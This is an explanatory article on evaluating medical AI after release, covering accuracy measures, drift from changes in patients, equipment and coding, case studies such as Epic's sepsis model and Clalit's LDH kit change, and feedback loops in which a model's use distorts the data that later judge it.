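# Expert evaluation of medical AI after release: drift, feedback loops and monitoring

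## What expert validation at launch shows

Medical AI is software that uses a model fitted to earlier cases to produce a diagnosis, risk estimate, measurement or piece of clinical text from a patient's data. In the United States, products that count as medical devices generally need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,500 such authorisations between 1995 and June 2026. Most are in radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices counted up to December 2025 in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

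Before launch, a maker typically runs the product on a set of cases, compares the output with answers from clinicians or medical records, and reports how well the two agree. Hospitals may then use the product for years, and how useful the launch figures remain depends on what they originally established.

### Three systems and their reference standards

Measuring a model's accuracy requires a reference standard, which is the best available answer to compare its output with, such as a biopsy result, a recorded outcome or the verdict of a panel of experts. The source and cost of the reference standard vary with the kind of system.

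The Epic Sepsis Model estimates the risk that an inpatient has or will develop sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure triggered by infection. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, builds the model into its software. The model uses data already in the patient's chart (age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, medication), and the software alerts staff when the risk score is above a chosen threshold.

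For a risk score, the reference standard is an outcome in the record. The American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator is a particularly clear example. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was built from 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. The data already showed who had died or had a complication. Sepsis is harder to establish because researchers have to apply a written definition to the chart, and more than one is in use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* evaluates Epic's model against several of them. A patient the model doesn't flag can be a missed case under one definition and a true negative under another, even though the score is the same.

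Retinal photographs have no recorded answer, so experts have to supply one. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a model that reads these photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Its developers trained it on 128,175 graded photographs and validated it against the majority decision of at least seven board-certified ophthalmologists. Each ophthalmologist's grade is an expert label, meaning a qualified clinician's judgement on one case. Taking the majority gives each photograph a single answer and reduces the effect of individual errors. But if most of the panel make the same mistake, it becomes part of the reference standard, and a model that gets the case right is marked wrong.

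An AI scribe is a language model that drafts the note of a consultation. There is no single correct note, so the reference standard is the judgment of a clinician who checks the draft against the source evidence for correctness, completeness and safety. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a note that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Every sentence in such a note can be true, so a reader needs the transcript to notice the omission.

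Clinicians also disagree about faults of this sort. The same paper cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. The volume of notes also makes review difficult. One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week, and developers have begun to use other models to grade the text.

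### The measures, on one table

Suppose a sepsis score runs on 1,000 inpatients, 50 of whom have sepsis by the reference standard. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom the model raises no alert, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, here 40 of 135, or 30%. Although the sensitivity and specificity both look respectable, a nurse who answers every alert on this ward will find no sepsis seven times in ten.

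The 30% positive predictive value depends on how common sepsis is on this ward. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 240 alerts, 160 of them correct, giving a positive predictive value of 67%. Overall agreement is a poor substitute for any of these figures, because software that never raised an alert would agree with the reference standard on 950 patients, compared with 895 for the model in the table.

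All of this holds for one threshold. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every threshold at once. Researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at each possible threshold and measure the area beneath the curve. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half:

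AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

Here S₁ is the score of the patient with sepsis and S₀ is the score of the patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the model's only output were alert or no alert, the AUC from the table would be (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85. A model with a good AUC can still have a tiresome rate of false alarms, which is why *Transforming sepsis management* calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds that clinics would use.

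Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and the AUC does not measure it. Of the 135 patients with an alert, 40 (about 30%) had sepsis, so if their predicted risks averaged 30%, the model was well calibrated for them as a group. Doubling every predicted risk would not change the order of the patients or the AUC, but the group's average prediction would rise to 60%, twice the observed rate. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would then treat patients whose real risk is as low as about 10%.

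### One version, one population, one setting, one use

Validation means showing with data that a system performs well enough for a stated use, population and setting. It supports a much narrower claim than "this model works", as Epic's sepsis score illustrates.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, meaning random variation explains almost none of the difference between results, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to any particular hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. In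 one evaluation cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Performance can fall short of the developer's results from the first day of use, because patients, record-keeping and definitions of sepsis differ between hospitals.

In November 2022 Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model. Version 1 was a regression formula with fixed coefficients, while version 2 combines many decision trees and trains on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated version 2 on 227,091 inpatient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement on most results for version 1. Positive predictive value was still low, and performance still varied considerably between institutions. The two versions differ so much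 that evidence about version 1 is of little use in judging version 2. Because version 2 trains locally, two hospitals using it are not, strictly speaking, running the same model. The study recommends that each hospital validate the score for itself.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models, 61% evaluate accuracy locally and 44% check for bias, with lower rates at rural hospitals and those serving the most deprived areas.

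Measured accuracy also depends on how the system is used and how its scores are evaluated. The outside studies of version 1 used three different alert thresholds, each of which gives its own two-by-two table. When a score is recalculated throughout a stay, researchers can evaluate it once per patient, using the highest value, or once per prediction, and the two methods give different accuracy figures. A silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but those giving care don't see its output, can establish accuracy in the real setting but can't show what clinicians will do once they see the alerts.

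The gap between testing and use is often even wider for language models. Their makers can cite high scores on medical licensing questions, but Bielick and colleagues note that only 5% of 519 studies evaluating such models in health care used real patient data.

### Locked devices and hosted models

Most authorised devices are locked, meaning that the same input gives the same output until the manufacturer issues a new version. Afdideh and colleagues describe this as the general practice for marketed devices. China's regulator also forbids devices from continuing to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. In China, changing the algorithm normally counts as a major change and requires a new submission. So does retraining on new data if it changes performance by a statistically significant amount.

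A locked device can still receive updates. The maker of Fibresolve, a diagnostic system for lung fibrosis, updated it under a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance which updates are allowed and how each must be tested. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used in the retraining.

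A locked model stays the same after launch, while hospitals see new patients, replace scanners, and change their treatments and coding habits. These changes are known as drift, and they can make the model less accurate.

A product that runs on a hosted language model can also change when that model is updated. The product's maker may rent a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains, runs on its own servers and can update. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, about models that grade clinical text, that a supplier's update creates a new version even when the product name stays the same. The same reasoning applies to a scribe, so the note-drafting software that a hospital validated in March may be a different system in June.

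The US FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy, invites comment on monitoring these devices. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, whatever foundation model it uses. The agency also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates from the foundation model's supplier, for instance through contracts or technical controls. The discussion paper does not settle which generative tools count as medical devices, so some may reach clinics without FDA review.

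### How much evidence cleared devices have

Abulibdeh and colleagues collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages for all 1,357 devices on its list up to 5 December 2025, and searched PubMed for publications. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Of these, 12 had posted results in the registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main endpoint was patient-centred, a category that covers death, major illness, hospital readmission, daily functioning and quality of life. Of the other 31 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate and three measured workflow. Most of the 34 trials were small, and industry sponsored 32 of them. The paper describes the trials as prospective, but its table of designs lists four as retrospective.

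The legal route to market explains much of this. Most AI devices go through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, under which a manufacturer must show "substantial equivalence" to a product already on sale but does not have to run a prospective trial.

So for nearly every cleared device (97.5%), this search found no registered trial of whether patients fare better when clinicians use it. Many devices had still undergone some clinical testing by the time they were cleared. RAPS (2025), the news service of a regulatory professionals' society, covered a study of 903 devices in which 505 (55.9%) had a clinical performance study at clearance. Those studies tend to be modest, and the public evidence at launch, where there is any, usually measures accuracy on stored cases. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found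 six randomised trials. Where the FDA summary stated how the maker collected its data, 83% of studies were retrospective, and where it gave a sample size, the median was 300.

The count also doesn't measure how good the devices are. A device without a trial may be excellent, and three trials measured patient outcomes, but the count doesn't show whether those outcomes improved. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they will have missed unregistered studies and work that companies kept private. The search could also have missed trials that began after clearance, since the FDA's summary would contain no link to them. They had no comparison group of non-AI devices, which might have shown similar results. They grant that missing public evidence does not by itself mean deficient oversight.

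Thin evidence at launch makes later decline harder to detect. If 60 of 300 stored cases have the disease and the model finds 48 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 90%. A later fall of five percentage points would be well within that interval. If nobody measured the benefit to patients at launch, there is also no baseline for detecting its loss.

### The cycle of continued evaluation

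Validation before launch can be the first round of evaluation that continues for as long as the product is in use. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people who work at Google, calls for evaluation while the base model is being developed, while the product is being developed, and after deployment, with findings from real use shaping the next version. In simplified form, each round has four steps.

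1. Observe. The hospital or the maker records what went into the system, what came out, which version was running and what the clinicians did next.
2. Compare with a reference standard. For the sepsis score, someone applies the definition of sepsis to the chart; for the retinal reader, ophthalmologists grade photographs; for the scribe, a clinician reads notes against transcripts.
3. Decide. A person with the authority to act sets the result against limits fixed beforehand, and lets the system run on, investigates, restricts its use or suspends it.
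4. Change. The maker or the hospital moves the alert threshold, recalibrates, retrains, replaces the model or withdraws it. An altered system is a new version and needs revalidation, a repeat of the validation, before anyone relies on the old figures again.

Observation takes little effort because software can log its own output. Comparing that output with a reference standard takes more, and how much depends on the standard. The surgical risk calculator's outcomes are recorded during routine care, whereas checking a scribe's notes takes a clinician's time. A hospital that observes without comparing will know how many alerts fired and how many notes its doctors signed, but both numbers can stay steady while accuracy falls.

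## How changes in patients, equipment and practice degrade a validated model

If a locked model becomes less accurate at a hospital where it used to do well, the cause is a change in the cases it receives, the outcomes that follow, or the relation between the two. Any such change counts as drift, whether or not it reduces accuracy.

### Three types of drift

Write X for what the model receives about a patient (laboratory values, pixels, diagnoses) and Y for the outcome it predicts. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome, and it splits in two ways:

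P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) describes the mix of inputs, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(Y | X) is the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines each type of drift by which of these terms changes and which stays fixed.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the model's inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of a diagnosis given those inputs, P(Y | X), does not. One example is a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, when the same findings still imply the same diagnosis. A new scanner has this effect if it produces sharper or darker images without altering what a given image implies about the patient.

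In a label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, many more people have the disease, but each case looks like earlier ones.

A new treatment guideline can cause a concept shift, in which P(Y | X) itself changes. If the guideline brings a better drug into use, patients die less often than earlier patients with the same chart, and a mortality model overestimates their risk. A guideline that redefines the disease changes P(Y | X) more directly, because the same patient now gets a different label.

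Real changes rarely affect only one term. If bright patches on a scan used to indicate disease and the new scanner makes healthy tissue brighter, both the mix of images and the meaning of a bright patch have changed. An epidemic of a new virus can alter all the terms at once.

### When a disease becomes rarer

Label shift is the easiest type to work through. Take a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and let prevalence fall from 10% to 2%, as it might when an epidemic ends. (The numbers are invented.)

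| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 16% |

The general formula, with π for prevalence, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The AUC stays the same, because the model still ranks sick patients above healthy ones as often as before. But five alerts in six are now false. Someone who only counted alerts might miss this and think the software had become less of a nuisance, because the total drops from 180 to 116.

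The predicted risks are also too high. By Bayes' rule, each patient's true odds of disease are now the predicted odds multiplied by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, here (0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90), or about 0.18. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1) now has a real risk of about 16%. A hospital that knows the new prevalence can apply this correction to every score without retraining the model. But the correction is exact only for a pure label shift. If the remaining cases are also milder, they are harder to tell from healthy patients, and sensitivity falls too.

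### Coding, software and habits

Hospital records can change while the patients stay the same. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), a study of two German hospitals, found that recorded delirium became more common over the years, most clearly at a specialist heart and diabetes centre. The rise coincided with a push to recognise and treat delirium better, so some of it probably reflected better recording. A model fitted to the earlier records would have learned to classify patients with undiagnosed delirium as not having it.

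Software changes can disrupt the mapping from patient records to a model's inputs. The University Hospital of Bern uses BEACON, a model that gives early warning of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had to revise this mapping when the hospital moved to a new data management system in 2024. The team then tested the model on data from the new system and ran a short silent trial.

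A hosted language model may itself change after validation. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the American College of Radiology's in-training examination, then repeated the questions several months later. GPT-4's answers differed 25.5% of the time. Some of those differences could come from the ordinary randomness of a language model's output, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of updates.

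Clinicians' habits matter because many inputs exist only if someone orders a test. In Bern, Noori and colleagues looked at BEACON's scores for patients who would go into circulatory failure within eight hours. When the last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old, the average predicted risk was 0.18. When it was more than 22 hours old, the average was 0.01, although these patients were about to deteriorate as well. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test order as a sign that doctors were worried. If the hospital cut back on routine blood tests, risk scores could fall with no improvement in anyone's health. (The model's own alarms may also change how often doctors order tests.)

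An earlier offline analysis of this problem found only a minor effect, but it had excluded time points with missing lactate or blood pressure measurements, which are where old values cause the problem.

### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should follow up first. The model predicts hospital admission over the coming year from 48 inputs, including the patient's most recent value for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks into the blood when tissue is damaged. Clalit trained the model in 2020 on data from January 2018 to January 2019 and tested it on the following year's data.

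In March 2023 Clalit switched centrally to a new LDH testing kit. In mid-2023 its system for monitoring the model's inputs flagged a shift in LDH, which an investigation traced to the kit. The model uses each patient's last recorded value, so the change spread slowly as patients came back for new tests, and the distribution kept diverging for 18 months.

To estimate the effect, the team ran the model retrospectively every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. By the end, nearly 10% of patients would have had their predicted risk shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% by more than one percentage point. Noori and colleagues point out that the same change in a more influential input could have had a larger effect.

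They also claim that monitoring caught a change that would otherwise have degraded performance. But the simulation compared scores only with other scores, not with actual admissions. It shows that the kit changed the output a little, but not whether accuracy fell. The case is still convincing evidence that a hospital can notice a changed input within months and find the cause.

### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

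The best-known case of drift in a deployed clinical model involves the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against scores from four health systems. They aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The share of inpatients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before that date to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it.

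The share more than doubled, but the number of alerts rose by only 43%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and their total census had fallen by 35%, which left a sicker population. Even if the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the smaller census would have raised the share to 14%. So a good part of the increase came from having fewer patients who were unlikely to set off an alert.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have correctly identified gravely ill patients, but hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and those responses may not suit a viral pneumonia. The relation between inputs and outcome probably changed too, since a fever in April 2020 was weaker evidence of a bacterial infection than a year earlier. The alert counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Under either explanation, nurses had more alerts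 to answer, which was sufficient reason to pause the alerts.

### The Michigan validation

Researchers at the same university also tested the model's accuracy, and people often conflate that study with the pandemic shutdown. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, for example, moves straight from one to the other. The accuracy study used data from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, covering nearly 30,000 patients and almost 40,000 hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63, and Bielick and colleagues cite it as an example of a model that looked good until someone tested it on a different population.

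The poor AUC of Epic's model in the Michigan study is mainly a failure to transfer to a new site. All the data predate the pandemic, and Epic's better figures came from other hospitals. Showing drift requires at least two measurements at the same site, with the later one worse, and the Michigan study provides only one. The two problems need different remedies, because a local test before launch would have exposed the poor AUC, but no test in 2019 could have predicted the alerts of April 2020.

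Both episodes involved version 1, which Epic has since followed with the locally trained version 2. Local training addresses much of the problem of transferring a model between hospitals, but it does less to prevent degradation over time. A model fitted to one hospital's records from 2023 can still become less accurate as that hospital changes.

### How fast models decline

Most studies that follow a clinical model for years at the same site describe slow change. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model trained to predict sepsis in intensive care from 2008–2010 data on patients admitted in 2017–2019. At a risk threshold of 10%, among 100 consecutive admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it did in 2008–2010. A hospital should want to know about a loss of that size,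 but the loss developed over most of a decade.

Guan and colleagues summarise several other studies. In one, four models of in-hospital mortality were tested on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland over two and a half years. They remained effective for more than a year and then declined gradually. Bielick and colleagues say the same study showed significantly worse performance, most noticeable at one year. The two descriptions are compatible because even a small decline can be statistically significant in a dataset of that size. In UK cardiac surgery data from 2012 to 2019, researchers found strong evidence that five risk models got worse. Over nine years, seven models of acute kidney injury kept their ability to rank patients, but their calibration deteriorated.

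The German study is the most detailed report of models maintaining their performance over time. Researchers, several of them from the software company Dedalus HealthCare, built separate models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at each hospital, trained them on data from earlier years and tested them on data from later years up to 2021. No AUC changed significantly between years, including the pandemic years. However, a steady AUC can hide problems, as it did for the sepsis model at the community hospital.

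| Year | Recorded sepsis | Stays with an alert | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 11.86% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 13.12% | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 14.65% | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 17.17% | 0.956 |

Alerts rose by 45% between 2018 and 2021, although sepsis was equally common in both years and the model missed about the same share of cases. The proportion of correct alerts must therefore have fallen by roughly 30%. The authors think the likely cause is that patients' records had grown longer, which gave the model more observations to react to. The trend began before COVID-19, and the specialist hospital saw no similar trend.

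Calibration also shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. To check whether this was because the kidney dataset was larger and the condition more common, the researchers shrank the dataset and artificially lowered the incidence, but calibration still did not shift. Their untested guess is that the labels explain the difference. Sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes, which depend on coding policy, while an algorithm assigned the kidney labels from laboratory values.

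The study found no significant difference between years in net benefit to clinical decisions at the thresholds that matter. This is good evidence of durability, but the study scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record is fullest and prediction is easiest. It was also a retrospective simulation, so nobody acted on the alerts.

### The claim that over 90% of models degrade

A much more pessimistic figure circulates in the medical literature. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) write that studies indicate "over 90% of AI models can experience temporal performance degradation". The number matches the first of the two works they cite. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) observed degradation in 91% of cases.

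The study covered 128 cases, each pairing one of four standard types of model with one of 32 datasets. Fifteen datasets recorded flight delays at US airports, 11 recorded share prices, two recorded the weather in Basel, and four came from outpatient facilities at a hospital. The hospital models predicted how long patients would wait for an examination. None of the cases involved a diagnosis, a risk of illness or any other clinical outcome.

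For each pairing the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. They trained a model on one year of data up to a random date t₀, tested it on data from dT days later, and computed how much its mean squared error (MSE) had grown:

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A value of 2 means the error has doubled. The 91% figure covers pairings in which the error got worse in one of several patterns, from gradual to explosive. The paper sets no minimum size for a decline to count, and the figure also includes models whose errors became more variable while the typical error stayed low.

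The experiment is reasonable evidence that models can degrade over time even on data with no abrupt changes. It doesn't show what share of clinical models degrade or become unsafe. The clinical studies above suggest that some deterioration over several years is common, that it often affects calibration or false alarms before ranking, and that its size varies with the condition and the hospital. These studies are too few and too varied to support an estimate of either share.

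### Drift without harm, and harm without visible drift

Input drift is a poor guide to accuracy because a model's average error has two ingredients:

average error = Σ P(x) · r(x)

Here r(x) is the error rate among patients with inputs x, and the sum runs over all possible inputs. A change in P(x) affects the average error only if it moves patients towards inputs where the model does better or worse. Suppose the error rate is 5% for patients under 65 and 15% for older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 40% to 60%, the average error rises from 9% to 11%. If the model were equally accurate in both groups, the same shift would not change the average error. If the share of older patients fell instead, the average error would fall.

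Vela and colleagues found examples of harmless drift in their own data. One model of patient traffic at the hospital kept almost the same error for several years, despite serious outliers and a downward trend in the data. The change in Clalit's LDH values was probably also harmless, because LDH carried too little weight to move most scores.

The reverse happens when r(x) rises while P(x) stays the same. The model's inputs are distributed as before, but patients' outcomes have changed, for example because a better treatment has come into use. Vela and colleagues saw a neural network predict the weather accurately for a year and then deteriorate, while a simpler regression model stayed accurate on the same data. They conclude that the deterioration had more to do with the model's stability than with the data. Their comparison shows that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't rule out that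 a slow change in the relation between inputs and outcome hurt one model more than the other.

A model's performance can also drop briefly, as happened at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, which uses Epic's software to predict which patients will miss appointments. Noori and colleagues examined 2.9 million of these predictions from May to December 2025. On days with severe weather, missed appointments rose by an average of 5.46 percentage points and the AUC, already a modest 0.646 on other days, fell by as much as 0.084. An appointment booked weeks earlier for the day of a flash flood can look the same as any other booking, so statistical checks on the inputs could easily have found nothing unusual. The decline became visible when the researchers compared the predictions with actual attendance.

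## How a model's use changes the data that later judge it

New scanners, test kits and epidemics change a model's data, but so does the model itself when it influences care. Suppose a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to start antibiotics a few hours earlier than she otherwise would, and this prevents the patient from developing sepsis. The record then shows worrying vital signs, a high risk score and no sepsis. An analyst who later evaluates the model on that record will count the alert as a false alarm. If a developer retrains the model on records like this one, the new version will underestimate the danger of such vital signs.

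This is a feedback loop: a model's output changes care or records, and someone then uses the changed data to judge or retrain a model. Computer scientists study it under the name performative prediction, a term that Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, credit to Perdomo and colleagues. Machine learning ordinarily assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. Under performative prediction the distribution depends on the model, and the model's expected error becomes:

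PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, z for a case (inputs and outcome), ℓ for the model's error on that case, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases once the model is in use. Both ℓ and D depend on θ, so a new version of the model changes its predictions and also the cases later used to test them.

In medicine, this feedback loop takes three forms. Treatment prompted by a warning can prevent the outcome, which makes a correct warning look false. A prediction of a poor outcome can lead clinicians to give less treatment, which makes the prediction come true. A clinician can also read a scan with the model's answer on the screen, and the hospital then stores that reading as the reference standard.

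### Warnings that prevent the outcome

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inpatients would develop sepsis if nobody saw the model's alerts. The model flags 80 of them, along with 90 patients who would stay free of sepsis, and treatment then prevents half of the flagged cases. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Without alerts | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, sepsis | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, no sepsis | 90 | 130 |
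| Not flagged, sepsis | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, no sepsis | 810 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 80/100 (80%) | 40/60 (67%) |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 (47%) | 40/170 (24%) |
| Specificity | 810/900 (90%) | 810/940 (86%) |

The model made the same predictions in both columns. Treatment prompted by its alerts prevented sepsis in 40 people, which lowered its measured accuracy. If treatment had prevented every flagged case, the observed sensitivity and positive predictive value would both be zero.

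The size of the distortion depends on how often clinicians act on alerts and how well the treatment works. Assuming that treatment prevents half of all flagged cases is generous. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* assumes that intervention prevents 10% of the hospital readmissions it targets and cites a meta-analysis with an average reduction of 18%. If treatment prevented 18% of the flagged sepsis cases, the observed sensitivity would be 77% and the predictive value 39%. A hospital could easily mistake a gap of that size for ordinary drift.

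Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show the same effect with a published model based on health records. They simulated interventions for some flagged patients who had received none, and changed some of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones. The AUC fell steeply as the simulated interventions became more frequent and more effective, although the model's ability to predict had not changed. A hospital that saw such a fall and concluded that the model had got worse might retrain or abandon it, even though it was helping patients.

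### Predictions that cause the outcome

The opposite distortion occurs when clinicians reserve a treatment for patients who are likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from palliative radiotherapy. A medical centre wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of needless treatment, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. The centre then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

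In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, all with fast-growing tumours, and the AUC rises to 0.71.

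van Amsterdam and colleagues define the two halves of the problem separately. Write π₀ for the old treatment policy and π_f for the policy that follows model f. The model is self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment:

AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀)

It is harmful to a group of patients with features x if their expected outcome is worse under the new policy. When Y = 1 means survival, that condition is:

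P_f(Y = 1 | X = x) < P₀(Y = 1 | X = x)

A model that meets both conditions is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC would see nothing wrong with it. A high AUC before deployment offers no protection, because both conditions depend on who gains or loses treatment and what the treatment does for them, not on how well the model ranked patients in the old data.

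In a simplified setting, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on who received treatment before the model was introduced and who receives it now.

| Before the model | With the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | High-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Patients with a good prognosis treated | Benefit | Harm |
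| Everybody treated | Only patients with a good prognosis treated | Harm | Benefit |

The sepsis example belongs in the top row, where a falling AUC is a good sign, and the radiotherapy example belongs in the bottom row. But a hospital can't just look up its own case in the table, because the proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature, an old policy that treated everyone or no one, and an unchanging mix of patients. Sepsis wards, for instance, were already treating many patients, but not all, before any model existed.

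van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUC in outside validations, such as the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, could partly reflect beneficial use. That is possible in principle, but it can't explain much of the Michigan result. The model there missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, as *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts. For treatment alone to pull an 80% sensitivity down to 33%, it would have to prevent about 70 of the 80 flagged cases, and no one claims that sepsis alerts work that well.

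### Why unchanged calibration can be a bad sign

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. A hospital therefore can't assume that calibration is a safer measure than the AUC.

Suppose the model gives a group of patients a risk of 47%. If it is calibrated on both the old and the new data, 47% of that group had the outcome under the old policy and 47% have it under the new one. Since the outcome rate has not changed, either the group's treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. In both cases the predictions were useless for deciding on treatment. In the sepsis example, because the alerts worked, only 24% of flagged patients develop sepsis after deployment, so a model that predicted 47% for them would be badly calibrated.

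The theorem applies less broadly in a real hospital. A score based on many features can group different kinds of patients together, so benefit to some could offset harm to others. Drift from other causes could also return the outcome rate to its original level. Even so, the result undermines the common practice of treating steady calibration as proof that nothing is wrong.

### Readings made with the answer on the screen

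Where the reference standard is a clinician's reading, as with retinal photographs, clinicians who see the model's output first will record some of its mistakes as correct answers. They may do this because of automation bias or because the case was hard.

This example uses the earlier numbers, with scans in place of inpatients. Of 1,000 scans, 100 show disease, and the model flags 80 of these and 90 healthy scans. If clinicians adopt the model's answer in half of the cases where it is wrong and are otherwise always right, they will record 10 of the 20 missed cases as healthy and 45 of the 90 false alarms as disease. The record then contains 135 cases of disease, of which the model flagged 125. Its measured sensitivity is 93% and its positive predictive value 74%, compared with true values of 80% and 47%. If clinicians always deferred to the model, both measured figures would be 100%.

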